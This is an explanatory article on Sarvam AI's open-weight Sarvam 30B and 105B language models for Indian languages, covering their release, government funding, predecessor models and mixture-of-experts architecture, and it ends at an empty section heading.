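# Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B, open-weight language models for Indian languages

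## What was released in March 2026

Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B are large language models made by Sarvam AI, a company in Bengaluru. Sarvam trained both from scratch in India, on computing time subsidised by the Indian government, and gave extra weight to Indian languages. It announced the models on 18 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi and published their weights on 6 March under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Both were already in commercial use. According to the release post, *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the 30B ran Samvaad, a platform for conversational agents that can hold telephone calls, and the 105B ran Indus, a chat assistant that can search the web.

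### How such a model works

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. A token can be a whole word but is often a fragment of one, and a separate component called the tokenizer splits text into tokens. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats. It computes these probabilities using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Sarvam 30B has about 30 billion parameters and Sarvam 105B has about 105 billion.

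Training sets a model's parameters in two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved them. Sarvam pre-trained the 30B on 16 trillion tokens and the 105B on 12 trillion, using a mix of computer code, web pages, specialised reference text, mathematics and multilingual material. A model that has only been pre-trained can continue a document but is unreliable in conversation, so post-training turns it into an assistant. Sarvam first fine-tuned its models on a large set of requests paired with good answers, then had them attempt tasks and rewarded successful attempts, a method called reinforcement learning.

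The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including instructions, earlier conversation, attached documents and the answer itself. The 105B's window is 128,000 tokens, which in English is the length of a full novel, since an English token averages about three-quarters of a word. Outlook Business likened the window to a long book chapter or several long documents together, which understates its size, at least in English.

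Both models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering, and a plain mode without them. The steps help with mathematics and code, but the extra tokens take time and money to produce. Reasoning is on by default in Sarvam's API, the service through which other companies' software sends requests to the models, but developers can turn it off. *Sarvam-105B*, Sarvam AI's developer documentation for the larger model, warns that reasoning can use up a tight output limit and leave no room for a visible answer. On the smaller model's Hugging Face page, Sarvam AI's *sarvam-30b*, users who had downloaded the model opened two threads to complain that they could not turn reasoning off.

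Both models accept and produce only text, according to *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), a profile by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models. When Sarvam tried the 105B on an engineering entrance paper that included diagrams, it first had Google's Gemini 3 Pro describe the diagrams in words. Padmanabhan's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026) describes a demonstration at the summit in which a chatbot named Vikram conversed in Hindi, Punjabi and other languages on a basic keypad phone. With a text-only model, such a call also needs one model to transcribe the caller's speech and another to read the reply aloud. Sarvam makes models for both tasks. *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), by the Indian government's press office, PIB, lists Saaras, which transcribes 22 Indian languages, and Bulbul, which speaks 11.

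### The two models side by side

Sarvam built both models as mixtures of experts, in which each layer holds many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any one token. The total number of parameters determines how much memory such a model takes up, while the number of active parameters, those used to process a single token, determines how much arithmetic each token requires.

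| | Sarvam 30B | Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 32 billion | 106 billion |
| Active parameters | 2.4 billion | 10.3 billion |
| Pre-training tokens | 16 trillion | 12 trillion |
| Context window | 64K tokens | 128K tokens |
| Intended use | Real-time conversation, voice agents | Multi-step reasoning, coding, agentic tasks |

In an agentic task, the model works through many steps using tools such as web search or a code terminal. In an example from Indus in the release post, a user in Vijayawada asks in Telugu where to play pickleball near a certain road junction, what to buy and how much it will all cost. The 105B runs four web searches in English, then answers in Telugu.

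Several numbers in the table differ from those published elsewhere. The total parameter counts come from Artificial Analysis; Sarvam rounds them down in the models' names. The active parameter counts changed between the announcement and the release. IANS's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B models, claims edge over global rivals*, a news agency report from the day of the summit, gives 1 billion for the smaller model and 9 billion for the larger. The models' download pages give 2.4 billion and 10.3 billion, which are the better figures to use because they describe the files people can download. These two figures may not be strictly comparable. The smaller model's page, Sarvam AI's *sarvam-30B* (2026), specifies 2.4 billion "non-embedding" parameters, which excludes the lookup table that converts tokens into numbers at the start of the computation. Sarvam doesn't say whether the 10.3 billion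 also excludes it.

Sources disagree most about the context window of the 30B, which they give as 32K, 64K, 65K or 128K. The 64K and 65K figures are the same, since 64K in computing usually means 64 × 1,024, or 65,536, which some writers round to 65K. Sarvam AI's *sarvam-30b-gguf*, the page for a compressed version, lists this as the maximum length at which Sarvam ran its own tests of the model. The 32K figure dates from the summit, and Open Source For You's *Sarvam Releases 30B And 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0* still repeated it after the release. Either Sarvam lengthened the window between February and April, when Artificial Analysis listed 65K, or the company had announced a cautious setting.

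Sarvam's API added to the confusion about context windows because it temporarily offered variants with fixed windows of 16K for the 30B and 32K for the 105B. Sarvam AI's *Change Log* (2026) records their removal in May, after which the API served the ordinary versions with "their full context windows" of 64K for the 30B and 128K for the 105B. Vultr's *Sarvam 30b*, a cloud provider's deployment guide, lists 128K for the 30B, which conflicts with the 64K in Sarvam's documentation.

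In July, Sarvam AI withdrew the 30B from its API and told developers to move to the 105B, which has run on newer weights since November (Sarvam AI, 2026). The original 30B is still available to download.

### What anyone could download

Sarvam released the weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and on AIKosh, the Indian government's repository. The 30B file on AIKosh is 59.92 gigabytes, or about two bytes per parameter. AIKosh has had fewer downloads: at the start of December 2026, it showed 221 for the 30B and 764 for the 105B since release, while Hugging Face showed 1,399 in a single month for one compressed copy of the 105B. People who did not want to run the models themselves could use the Indus app or the API, which was free in early April.

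The company calls this an open-source release, though "open weights" is more exact. Anyone can download the trained parameters and, without asking Sarvam, run them on their own machines or train them further for their own purposes. A stricter standard of open source would also require the training data and training code, so that outsiders could check what went into the model and repeat the work. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, one of which appears in Sarvam's comparison tables, meet that standard. Sarvam's release post links to the weights, sample code for running them and the questions from its Indian-language test, but it describes the training data only in outline. The later argument over whether the models are "open" at all covers how much this matters and what the Apache licence does and does not secure.

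### The date of the release

Sources disagree about when the weights came out, mostly by a day or two. The AIKosh page for the 30B has an unlabelled time stamp of 04/03/26, and the page for the 105B, Sarvam AI's *sarvam-105b* (2026), has one of 06/03/26. With the day first, as is usual in India, these are 4 and 6 March. Reading the month first would give 3 April and 3 June, but Artificial Analysis was already describing both sets of weights as available on AIKosh on 2 April. The suggested citation in Sarvam AI's *sarvam-105b-fp8* on Hugging Face is dated 3 March, so the company was probably writing its model pages by then. Vultr gives 5 March for both models. API Evangelist's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* (2026), a catalogue entry for the release post, dates the post to 6 March, and Open Source For You gives the same date for the official rollout.

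Sarvam most likely uploaded the files over several days and announced the release on 6 March, when both models were available.

Every dated record of the weights is from March, but Kanchwala reports in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that Pratyush Kumar, one of Sarvam's two founders, said in November that the company had completed and open-sourced the 105B in February. At the summit on 18 February, the company was still saying that it would release the models as open source, according to Padmanabhan, so Kumar was probably thinking of the announcement.

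### The languages the models are for

The Eighth Schedule of India's constitution lists 22 languages, and products meant to cover the whole country are usually judged by how many of these "scheduled languages" they support. They range from Hindi, with hundreds of millions of speakers, to Sanskrit, which hardly anyone speaks at home. By Sarvam's count, the 22 languages use 12 scripts. Hindi, Marathi and Nepali share Devanagari, while Tamil, Telugu and Odia each have their own script. Urdu uses a form of the Arabic script, and Santali has an alphabet that dates from 1925.

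A model that mastered all 12 scripts would still miss much of what people type, because Indians often write their languages in Latin letters in messages and online. No authority fixes the spelling, so the Hindi word for "no" may be spelled *nahi*, *nahin* or *nahee*. Some romanized words also look exactly like English ones. In Hindi, *main* means "I", *the* means "were" and *is* can mean "this". Hindi speakers may also mix in English, as in *meeting kal shift kar do* ("move the meeting to tomorrow"), a Hindi sentence with two English words. This blend is called Hinglish, and India Science and Technology's *Sarvam AI Unveils Indigenous Multilingual Foundation Models at India AI Impact Summit*, an article on a government portal, lists it among the kinds of text in Sarvam's training data. The same article notes that many Indian users would rather speak than type, which is one reason the company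 cares so much about telephone calls.

Models trained mostly on English serve these users badly, for two main reasons. The simpler one is a lack of training text in their languages. A model learns grammar, idiom and local knowledge from its training text, so if that text contains little Odia, the model may understand a question but still reply in stiff, bookish phrases, or slip into English or the wrong script. Sarvam's own language test has separate marks for fluency, for using the correct language and script, and for giving a useful answer.

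The other reason is the tokenizer. Developers build one by finding the strings of characters that appear most often in a sample of text and giving each its own token. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while an Odia word is split into short fragments or, at worst, into bytes. A Latin letter takes one byte to store and a letter in most Indian scripts takes three, so a six-letter word in one of those scripts could become 18 tokens.

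A tokenizer's fertility is the average number of tokens it uses per word. Suppose, with invented but plausible figures, that a tokenizer needs 1.5 tokens for an English word and 6 for an Odia word. A reply with the same number of words then takes about four times as long to generate in Odia and, because providers charge by the token, costs four times as much. A 64K-token context window that holds about 44,000 English words holds about 11,000 Odia words.

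Sarvam designed its tokenizer for all 22 scheduled languages, and reports the largest efficiency gains over other open tokenizers in less-resourced ones such as Odia, Santali and Manipuri. Its language test also covers all 22. AIKosh lists the 105B with 22 language codes besides English, although one of them, *bo*, is the code for Tibetan and presumably stands for Bodo. But Sarvam devoted a substantial part of its training budget to text in the ten most-spoken Indian languages, and its developer documentation lists only those ten and English as supported, with no commitment about the quality of answers in other languages such as Santali.

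## How Sarvam came to train its own models, October 2024 to February 2026

Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar founded Sarvam in July 2023. Both had worked at AI4Bharat, an Indian-language AI research group based at the engineering university IIT Madras and backed by Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani. Sarvam raised $41 million in December 2023, according to Maginative's *Sarvam AI Launches Open-Weights Sarvam-2B Model and Suite of AI Products*. The company trained its first language model, a small one, from scratch.

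### Sarvam-1

In August 2024, Sarvam published an early version called Sarvam-2B, which had been pre-trained on 2 trillion of a planned 4 trillion tokens. The finished model, Sarvam-1, followed in October. It has 2 billion parameters and covers English and ten Indian languages: Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu.

About half of the training text was in the Indian languages, and the rest was English and code. Hindi made up about a fifth of the Indian half, and the other nine languages had roughly equal shares. Because good text in most of these languages is scarce, Sarvam relied on synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes or translates. The announcement, Sarvam AI's *Sarvam 1*, does not explain how the company made this text or how much of the total was synthetic. Sarvam's documents were on average twice as long as those in Sangraha,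 an open collection made up mostly of web pages, and eight times as likely to be scientific or technical. But one of the samples Sarvam published, a Hindi passage on algebra, introduces symmetric polynomials with the word for "equivalent" before using the right term in the next sentence, the kind of mistake that machine translation produces.

Sarvam also built its own tokenizer, which averaged 1.4 to 2.1 tokens per word across the supported languages. Other multilingual models needed 4 to 8 tokens for a word in an Indian script. Using fewer tokens per word lets a model train on more text with the same amount of computation. Sarvam estimated that its 2 trillion Indian-language tokens held as much text as 6 to 8 trillion tokens from other popular tokenizers.

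To test the model, Sarvam translated four English benchmarks into the ten languages and added a set of translation, summarising and question-answering tasks from Google. The table compares some of the results with those of two Meta models. MMLU and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, scored as the percentage of correct answers. The last two rows use other scales, where higher is also better.

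| Test | Sarvam-1 (2B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, English | 47.6 | 52.7 | 61.2 |
| MMLU, Indian languages | 44.4 | 33.4 | 38.3 |
| ARC-Challenge, English | 65.0 | 67.5 | 79.0 |
| ARC-Challenge, Indian languages | 58.5 | 36.5 | 45.0 |
| Translation from English | 39.8 | 27.1 | 34.2 |
| Questions on an Indian-language passage | 41.6 | 41.7 | 44.0 |

On MMLU, the larger Llama scored 23 points lower in Indian languages than in English, while Sarvam-1 scored 3 points lower. This is good evidence that a small model with the right text and tokenizer can beat one four times its size in these languages. Sarvam overstated the result in places. It wrote that Sarvam-1 beat the 3-billion-parameter Llama in all the translated benchmarks, but its own figures show the Llama ahead on two of them in English. Sarvam-1's highest score, 91% on a trivia test, came after Sarvam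 had changed the test from open-ended questions to multiple choice with randomly drawn wrong answers, which are often easy to rule out.

Hindi was an exception to the pattern. The 8-billion-parameter Llama translated into Hindi better than Sarvam-1 did (44.9 against 37.5), whereas Sarvam-1 was much better at translating into Telugu (45.8 against 32.1). There is far more Hindi than Telugu text online, so Meta's model was probably trained on enough Hindi for its larger size to help.

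Sarvam-1 still got more than half of the MMLU questions wrong in every language. It suited narrow jobs such as translation, where Sarvam found it four to six times faster than larger models of similar quality, but it was too weak to be a general assistant. A stronger model would need much more computing time. Sarvam had trained Sarvam-1 in five days on 1,024 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, in a cluster belonging to the Indian data-centre company Yotta. TelecomTalk's *Sarvam AI Launches Sarvam-1, New Language Model Optimised for Indian Languages* reports that Kumar called Sarvam-1 the first language model for which the data, research and computing were all Indian.

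### The government's offer

India's cabinet had approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore, or about $1.2 billion (a crore is 10 million). Jain and Thakur, in a white paper for the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, put the share for computing at ₹4,563 crore. On 30 January 2025 the mission invited proposals for foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI* notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its reasoning model R1 ten days earlier. The mission had received 506 proposals by the end of April, according to IndiaAI's *Building India's Foundational AI Models*.

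The government chose Sarvam first, on 26 April 2025. Three more startups, Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI, followed in the same phase. In September the government added eight more projects, for a total of twelve.

Sources disagree about the size of the model that Sarvam was supposed to build. Inc42's *Sarvam, Gnani Likely To Get Incentives For Building AI Models* cites a person with knowledge of the decision, who said the company had pitched a model with 70 billion parameters, while *IndiaAI Mission selects three new start-ups for building India's own foundation model* gives the figure as 120 billion. Sarvam's own statement, *The government of India selects Sarvam to build India's sovereign large language* (2025), gives no number but promises a model built "from scratch" in three variants: Sarvam-Large for advanced reasoning, Sarvam-Small for real-time use and Sarvam-Edge for phones and other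 devices. Judging by their intended uses, the 105B is Sarvam-Large and the 30B is Sarvam-Small.

### What the computing cost and who paid

Under the deal, Sarvam could use 4,096 Nvidia H100 GPUs for six months. That was more than 140 times the GPU-hours spent training Sarvam-1. Yotta owned and ran the machines.

The amount of public money involved is less clear, because official and press figures range from ₹98.68 crore to ₹246.72 crore. The larger figure is the price of the computing. Cloud companies had bid to supply the mission, and those on the approved list offered their GPUs at the lowest rates bid, according to an answer recorded by the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of India's parliament. The Press Information Bureau published the winning prices, which include ₹139 an hour for the type of H100 Sarvam used, reserved for six months. At that rate, 4,096 GPUs running continuously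 for 180 days cost about ₹246 crore. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups Building Foundational AI* gives almost the same figure, ₹246.71 crore, as the project cost.

The smaller figure is 40% of the larger one, which matches the mission's standard subsidy for computing. Outlook Business describes the subsidy as a system of coupons. That would make it a discount on Sarvam's bill, with the government paying its share to Yotta, although the answer to parliament mentions only support for "eligible end users" and not who receives the payment. Sarvam's award was the mission's largest at the time, accounting for ₹98.68 crore of the roughly ₹112 crore in GPU subsidies disbursed by then. IndiaAI's running register, *Number of Our Users*, now shows about ₹1,326 crore allocated.

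That leaves ₹148 crore of the bill. PIB puts the government's "financial and compute support" for Sarvam at ₹246.72 crore, which is the whole cost. An unnamed source told Outlook Business that the government would pay for 100% of the computing used by developers of foundation models, and that the 40% limit applied to other work. In Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*, Kumar called the arrangement "compute-for-equity". IndiaAI's *Information webinar on Call for Proposals for India's Foundation AI Models* sets out the mission's published terms, which also provided for grants or computing credits first and equity funding later. The state most likely covered the full bill, 40% of it as a subsidy and the rest in return for a claim on Sarvam's shares.

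One government document, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Stack* (2026), doesn't match the figures for Sarvam's award. It states that startups building sovereign models receive up to 25% of their computing costs through a mix of grants and equity. But it describes the programme in general and does not mention Sarvam's award, so the figures specific to Sarvam are the better guide to what the company got.

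The government's stake in Sarvam is probably small. *MeitY may seek equity in exchange for subsidised GPU access* reported that in 2025 the IT ministry was considering taking 2% to 4% of each startup that received GPU grants, and that some investors worried about conflicts of interest. Free Press Journal's *Centre may take 1-2% stake in AI startup Sarvam under IndiaAI Mission*, citing the Economic Times, later reported that the government was expected to hold 1% to 2% of Sarvam. It also said the government holds debentures, which are debt, and that these must convert into shares. Sarvam was then raising $300 million at a valuation of about $1.5 billion, so the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. The full computing bill, about $28 million, and the unsubsidised part, about $17 million, both fall within that range, so the size of the stake doesn't show which of the two the government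 exchanged for shares.

Public funding also put Sarvam under pressure to release its models openly. Paras Chopra, who founded the software company Wingify, asked why privately funded startups were doing so while a taxpayer-supported one was not. Sarvam then promised to publish its models under permissive licences.

### Sarvam-M

On 23 May 2025, four weeks after its selection, Sarvam released Sarvam-M, a model with 24 billion parameters. Rather than training one from scratch, Sarvam had taken Mistral Small, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, and trained it further for Indian languages, mathematics and code. Sarvam was open about the model's origin, and the M in its name stands for Mistral. Sarvam AI's technical report *Sarvam-M*, the first in a planned series, presents the work as an exploration of post-training. The model was not one of the three variants that Sarvam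 had promised the government.

Sarvam started from 11.5 million prompts in public datasets and cut them to 3.7 million by removing near-duplicates and favouring harder and better-written ones. It prepared about a third of these in Indian languages, with half of that third in the native script, a quarter mixed with English and a quarter in Latin letters. Sarvam used other companies' models to generate the answers. For formal Indian-language prompts it chose DeepSeek R1, which scored highest of the three models Sarvam compared.

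Answers taken from other models can carry those models' political bias. One reply to a question about redistricting in the United States turned into a statement of China's policy of non-interference in other countries' affairs. Sarvam flagged about 0.5% of its examples for political or cultural bias and replaced the answers. It rewrote about another 5% to suit Indian settings, then fine-tuned the model and applied reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program could check.

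Sarvam's model scored an average of 20% higher than the original Mistral model on Indian-language tests and 21.6% higher on mathematics, according to Sarvam. The largest gain was on school mathematics problems in romanized Indian languages, where accuracy rose from 44% to 82%. Scores on English general knowledge fell by about one point. These figures overstate the effect of the Indian-language training, because Sarvam tested its own model with reasoning switched on, a mode the original Mistral Small lacked.

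On 24 May Deedy Das, an investor at the American venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, posted that Sarvam-M had drawn 23 downloads in two days. He contrasted this with an open model by two Korean students that had reached about 200,000 in a month, and called the comparison "embarrassing", according to Outlook Business' *Zoho's Sridhar Vembu Weighs In on Sarvam-M*. The number is uncertain, since a post on the community site StartupTalky gives 334 downloads for the same two days, and neither count could show much about a specialised model so soon after its release. But even the higher count was low for a company with a billion-dollar valuation and a government mandate.

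A more serious objection was that Sarvam had fine-tuned a Mistral model instead of building its own. Puneet Pandey, founder of the software company Ojas Softech, told Agarwal (2025, *Can Sarvam justify its $53 mn backing and govt mandate*) that "fine-tuning is now a commodity". He said that hundreds of Indian companies had fine-tuned models, and that one with Sarvam's money and access to GPUs should have built "a true model".

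Raghavan replied that Sarvam-M was an "important stepping stone" towards sovereign AI. Aashay Sachdeva defended the model by posting examples of it answering questions in Hindi from that year's JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, argued that instant success was neither necessary nor sufficient for lasting impact. Jaspreet Bindra, founder of the firm AI & Beyond, told Agarwal that building a multilingual model of this size was "no small feat" in India, but this didn't address the critics' point, since Mistral had done the pre-training.

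### Why "from scratch" became the test

Sarvam had set this standard itself. In its April statement, it used the phrase "from scratch" to describe what the government was paying for, but within a month its most prominent release was an adapted French model. Sarvam-1 met the standard, but with 2 billion parameters it was too small to satisfy the critics. Pre-training a large model means choosing trillions of tokens of text and keeping thousands of GPUs working together for weeks, and success with a 2-billion-parameter model is only weak evidence that a team can train one with 100 billion.

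Sarvam also had practical reasons to train its own models. A developer who fine-tunes an existing model usually keeps its tokenizer, so Indian-language text still takes more tokens than necessary. The developer also inherits the original company's choice of pre-training data. Sarvam found that Mistral Small lacked basic competence with whole numbers and arithmetic in Hindi, and had to correct this afterwards. By pre-training its own models, Sarvam could include more Indian-language text from the start.

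The main argument for fine-tuning was cost. Sarvam-M was far more capable than Sarvam-1, and a user who wanted a good Hindi assistant in mid-2025 had little practical reason to care where its weights came from. That argument was less useful to a company commissioned to show that India could make such a model itself.

Das's opinion of Sarvam had improved before the new models appeared. Business Today's *From embarrassing to impressive* (2026) reported on 7 February that Das was now praising Sarvam's technical achievements and couldn't remember when an Indian software product had last made such an impression.

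### The summit launch

Sarvam announced the 30B and the 105B on 18 February 2026, in a presentation that prominently described them as trained "from scratch". The company also showed its Vikram chatbot and a pair of smart glasses. Its pavilion drew record crowds, according to The Federal's *All you need to know about Sarvam AI, the AI Summit ‘rockstar’* (2026), and government minister Amit Shah cited the company as a reason the future belonged to India.

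Kumar compared the 105B with two well-known foreign models, and IANS reported him as saying that it beat one of them, DeepSeek R1, on several benchmarks. South First's *Sarvam AI unveils LLMs trained for Indian languages, offers voice services* (2026) gives a more modest version, in which the 105B delivers similar intelligence at about one-sixth of R1's size. Both can be true if the models perform about equally overall and each does better on some tests. R1 was thirteen months old by then, so matching it showed that Sarvam could build a competent large model, but not that it had caught up with the leading companies.

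The other comparison was with Gemini Flash, Google's line of faster and cheaper models. Kumar said that the 105B cost less and did better on many benchmarks. The news agency reported this claim without specifying a version of Flash, which makes it hard to check because Google has changed both the price and the quality between versions. Kumar also made a more specific claim, that the 105B outperformed Gemini 2.5 Flash on Indian-language tasks. This was more plausible, given what Sarvam-1 had shown about models with extra Indian-language training.

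Several other Indian developers launched models at the summit:

- BharatGen, a group led by IIT Bombay, presented Param2, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion parameters. Its previous text model had 2.9 billion. BharatGen described Param2 as built from the ground up, and ETV Bharat's *Sarvam AI And BharatGen Unveil Their Latest AI Models* (2026) adds that it worked with Nvidia.
- Gnani.ai, one of the four startups in the mission's first phase, concentrated on speech. It showed a system that converts speech directly into speech and another that can clone a voice from less than ten seconds of audio, the latter in 12 Indian languages according to Elets eGov. Its co-founder Ananth Nagaraj told Outlook Business that the company's 5-billion-parameter model supported six languages and that it planned a 70-billion-parameter version within a year.
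- Tech Mahindra, an IT services company, worked with Nvidia on an 8-billion-parameter model for education that puts Hindi first.
- Fractal, an analytics company, launched Vaidya 2.0, a reasoning model for medical diagnosis and science.

Raghavan told Outlook Business that "sovereignty matters much more in AI than building the biggest models". Even so, the 105B had about six times as many parameters as Param2, the next largest of these models with a published size. Soket AI, which the government had selected in the same phase as Sarvam, was still developing a model of about 120 billion parameters.

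## How the two models are built

Both models are transformers, the design behind almost all current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers that every token passes through in order. According to NVIDIA, whose engineers helped Sarvam build the models, the 30B has 19 layers and the 105B has 32. The first layer of each model is dense, so every token uses all of it. The rest are mixture-of-experts layers.

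### One token's path through a layer

In the Hinglish sentence *meeting kal shift kar do*, the last word, *do*, could be the English verb or the Hindi word for "give", which here turns the sentence into a request. Assuming each word is one token, the model first looks up *do* in a table that has a row of 4,096 numbers, called a vector, for each of the roughly 262,000 tokens in its vocabulary. At this point the vector for *do* is the same whether the rest of the sentence is Hindi or English.

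Each layer then changes the vector in two steps. First, attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Second, a feed-forward network processes the vector without information from other tokens. In most layers of these models, that network is a set of experts. Both steps add their result to the vector instead of replacing it, so later layers can still use what earlier ones computed.

For attention, the model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query for *do* with the key of every token so far by multiplying them number by number and adding the products. A high total means a good match. The model converts the totals into weights that sum to 1 and uses them to average the tokens' values. If *kal* and *kar* get high weights, the result pushes the vector for *do* towards its Hindi meaning.

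Every layer does this 64 times in parallel, in copies called heads that use different matrices. Different heads can pick up different relationships, such as the one between a verb and its object. Another matrix merges the 64 results into a single vector of 4,096 numbers.

Next, in the feed-forward step, a small component called the router scores the layer's 128 experts for the token and selects six in the 30B or eight in the 105B. One shared expert also processes every token. The layer adds up the outputs of these seven or nine experts, and the token moves on to the next layer. After the last layer, a second large table converts the vector into a score for each possible next token.

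An expert consists of three matrices. In the 105B, two of them each turn the 4,096 numbers into a list of 2,048. The expert applies a smooth on-off function to one list, multiplies the result by the other list, and uses the third matrix to turn the product back into 4,096 numbers. The 30B's experts work the same way, but their lists have 1,024 numbers.

NVIDIA describes the shared expert as handling common features and the routed experts as handling specialised ones. Nobody designates an expert for Hindi or algebra. The specialities develop during training, according to what improves the model's predictions. The model selects experts separately in every layer, and in the 105B, choosing eight of 128 allows about 1.4 trillion combinations per layer.

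### How the router chooses

The router stores a vector for each expert and compares it with the token's vector in the same way that attention compares queries and keys. The result, r, can be any number. The router then converts it into a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−r))

Older mixture-of-experts models usually scored experts with softmax, which makes the scores in a layer sum to 1, so raising one expert's score lowers the others. Sigmoid scores are independent, so several experts can score highly at once. In its release post, Sarvam AI reports that sigmoid scoring spread tokens more evenly across experts and reduced "routing collapse", but it gives no measurements. Collapse is a feedback loop in which the router sends more tokens to a few experts early in training, those experts improve because they train on more tokens, and the router then sends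 them even more. The rarely used experts take up memory but contribute almost nothing. Uneven use also leaves GPUs idle, because different GPUs often hold different experts and the rest must wait for the busiest one.

The traditional remedy is to add a penalty for uneven use, called an auxiliary loss, to the quantity that training minimises. A strong penalty can make predictions worse by pushing tokens to unsuitable experts. Sarvam instead gave each expert a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when choosing experts. In the version of this method that DeepSeek published with its V3 model in December 2024, the training program slightly lowers the bias of experts that have received too many tokens and raises the bias of those that have received too few.

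Suppose one place is left and two experts have scores of 0.70 and 0.68. The first has been overused and has a bias of −0.03, while the second has a bias of zero. The adjusted scores are 0.67 and 0.68, so the second expert gets the token. The bias affects only this choice, because the router weights the expert's output using its original score of 0.68.

To set those weights, the router divides each selected expert's score by the sum of the selected scores and multiplies the result by 2.5. This multiplier is the routed scaling factor, and both models use the same value. The whole feed-forward step is then:

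output = shared expert + 2.5 × weighted average of the selected experts

Without the factor of 2.5, the shared expert would tend to outweigh the routed ones, because averaging vectors that point in unrelated directions partly cancels them out. By a rough calculation, the average of eight such vectors of equal length is about 35% (1/√8) as long as each one. Multiplying by 2.5 brings it to 88%. With six experts, as in the 30B, the figure is 102%.

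The first layer is dense, with no router. DeepSeek also used a dense first layer, explaining in its January 2024 DeepSeekMoE paper that the load there took especially long to balance. Sarvam made the 105B's dense layer 16,384 wide, the combined width of eight experts, so it uses about as much computation per token as the layers above it.

### Where the parameters are

The published dimensions are enough to calculate the size of both models. Each expert in the 105B has three matrices of 4,096 × 2,048 parameters, or about 25.2 million parameters in total. The model has 128 routed experts in each of 31 layers, so its 3,968 routed experts contain about 99.9 billion parameters. The same calculation for the 30B gives 2,304 experts of 12.6 million parameters each.

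The table gives the results for every part, in billions of parameters. The "used" columns count what the model needs to process one token.

| Part | 105B, stored | 105B, used | 30B, stored | 30B, used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 99.86 | 6.24 | 28.99 | 1.36 |
| Shared experts | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Dense first layer | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Attention | 3.03 | 3.03 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
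| Routers | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Input and output token tables | 2.15 | left out | 2.15 | left out |
| Total | 106.0 | 10.3 | 32.2 | 2.4 |

These totals agree with the figures from Artificial Analysis and Sarvam. The 30B's total also fits the 59.92-gigabyte file size listed on AIKosh. At two bytes each, 32.15 billion parameters take up 59.9 gigabytes, if a gigabyte means 1,024³ bytes.

Sarvam almost certainly left the token tables out of the 105B's active parameter count, as it did for the 30B, so the two counts are comparable. In the calculation, the 105B's active parameters add up to 10.3 billion only without the tables, and including the output table would bring the sum to 11.3 billion. NVIDIA's software documentation page *Sarvam* lists 3 billion active parameters for the 30B, perhaps because it includes the output table, which would give 3.4 billion before rounding.

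The dense-layer width in ApX's data sheet for Sarvam 105B fails this check. ApX gives 2,048, the same as a single expert, whereas Sarvam AI's own page for the model gives 16,384. A width of 2,048 would reduce the active parameter count to 10.1 billion, so Sarvam AI's figure is correct.

Experts make up about 95% of the 105B's stored parameters, but each token uses only a sixteenth of the routed experts. Every token uses all of the attention parameters, so attention makes up 29% of the parameters used per token, though only 3% of those stored.

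The token tables are large for models of this size. They have about twice as many rows as DeepSeek-V3's, and the extra rows let the tokenizer represent whole words and common fragments in Indian scripts as single tokens. In the 30B, the two tables together hold nearly as many parameters as all the layers use to process one token.

### Grouped-query attention in the 30B

Besides its parameters, a model needs memory for the keys and values of all previous tokens, which it uses to write each new one. The program running the model stores them in the KV cache because recomputing them every time would be very slow. The cache grows with every token, and each user's conversation needs a separate one.

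In the original transformer design, every attention head has its own keys and values, so a layer with 64 heads has 64 sets of them. Grouped-query attention, which Ainslie and colleagues at Google introduced in *GQA* (2023), reduces that number by having all the heads in a group share one set. Each head still has its own query, so heads in the same group can attend to different parts of the text.

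Sarvam's 30B has 64 query heads and four key-value heads, so 16 queries share each key and value. A key or value is 64 numbers long, and each number takes two bytes. The cache for one token is therefore:

4 heads × 64 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 19 layers × 2 bytes = 19,456 bytes

The 30B's key-value cache needs about 1.3 gigabytes for a full 64K-token window. It would need 20 gigabytes if all 64 attention heads stored their own keys and values. A telephone agent needs much less. NVIDIA and Sarvam modelled typical traffic for the 30B as 3,584 input tokens and 128 output tokens, which need about 72 megabytes of cache.

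The number of layers affects memory use as much as the sharing does. Researcher Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a collection of diagrams and fact sheets, lists 19 kibibytes (units of 1,024 bytes) of memory per token for Sarvam's 30B, and 96 for a research model that uses the layout of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both have about 30 billion parameters and use grouped-query attention, but the Qwen layout has 48 layers, while Sarvam chose fewer, wider ones. Fewer layers also suit live conversation, because a GPU can split up the work within a layer but has to finish one layer before starting the next. However, they give the model fewer successive steps in which to refine each token.

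### Latent attention in the 105B

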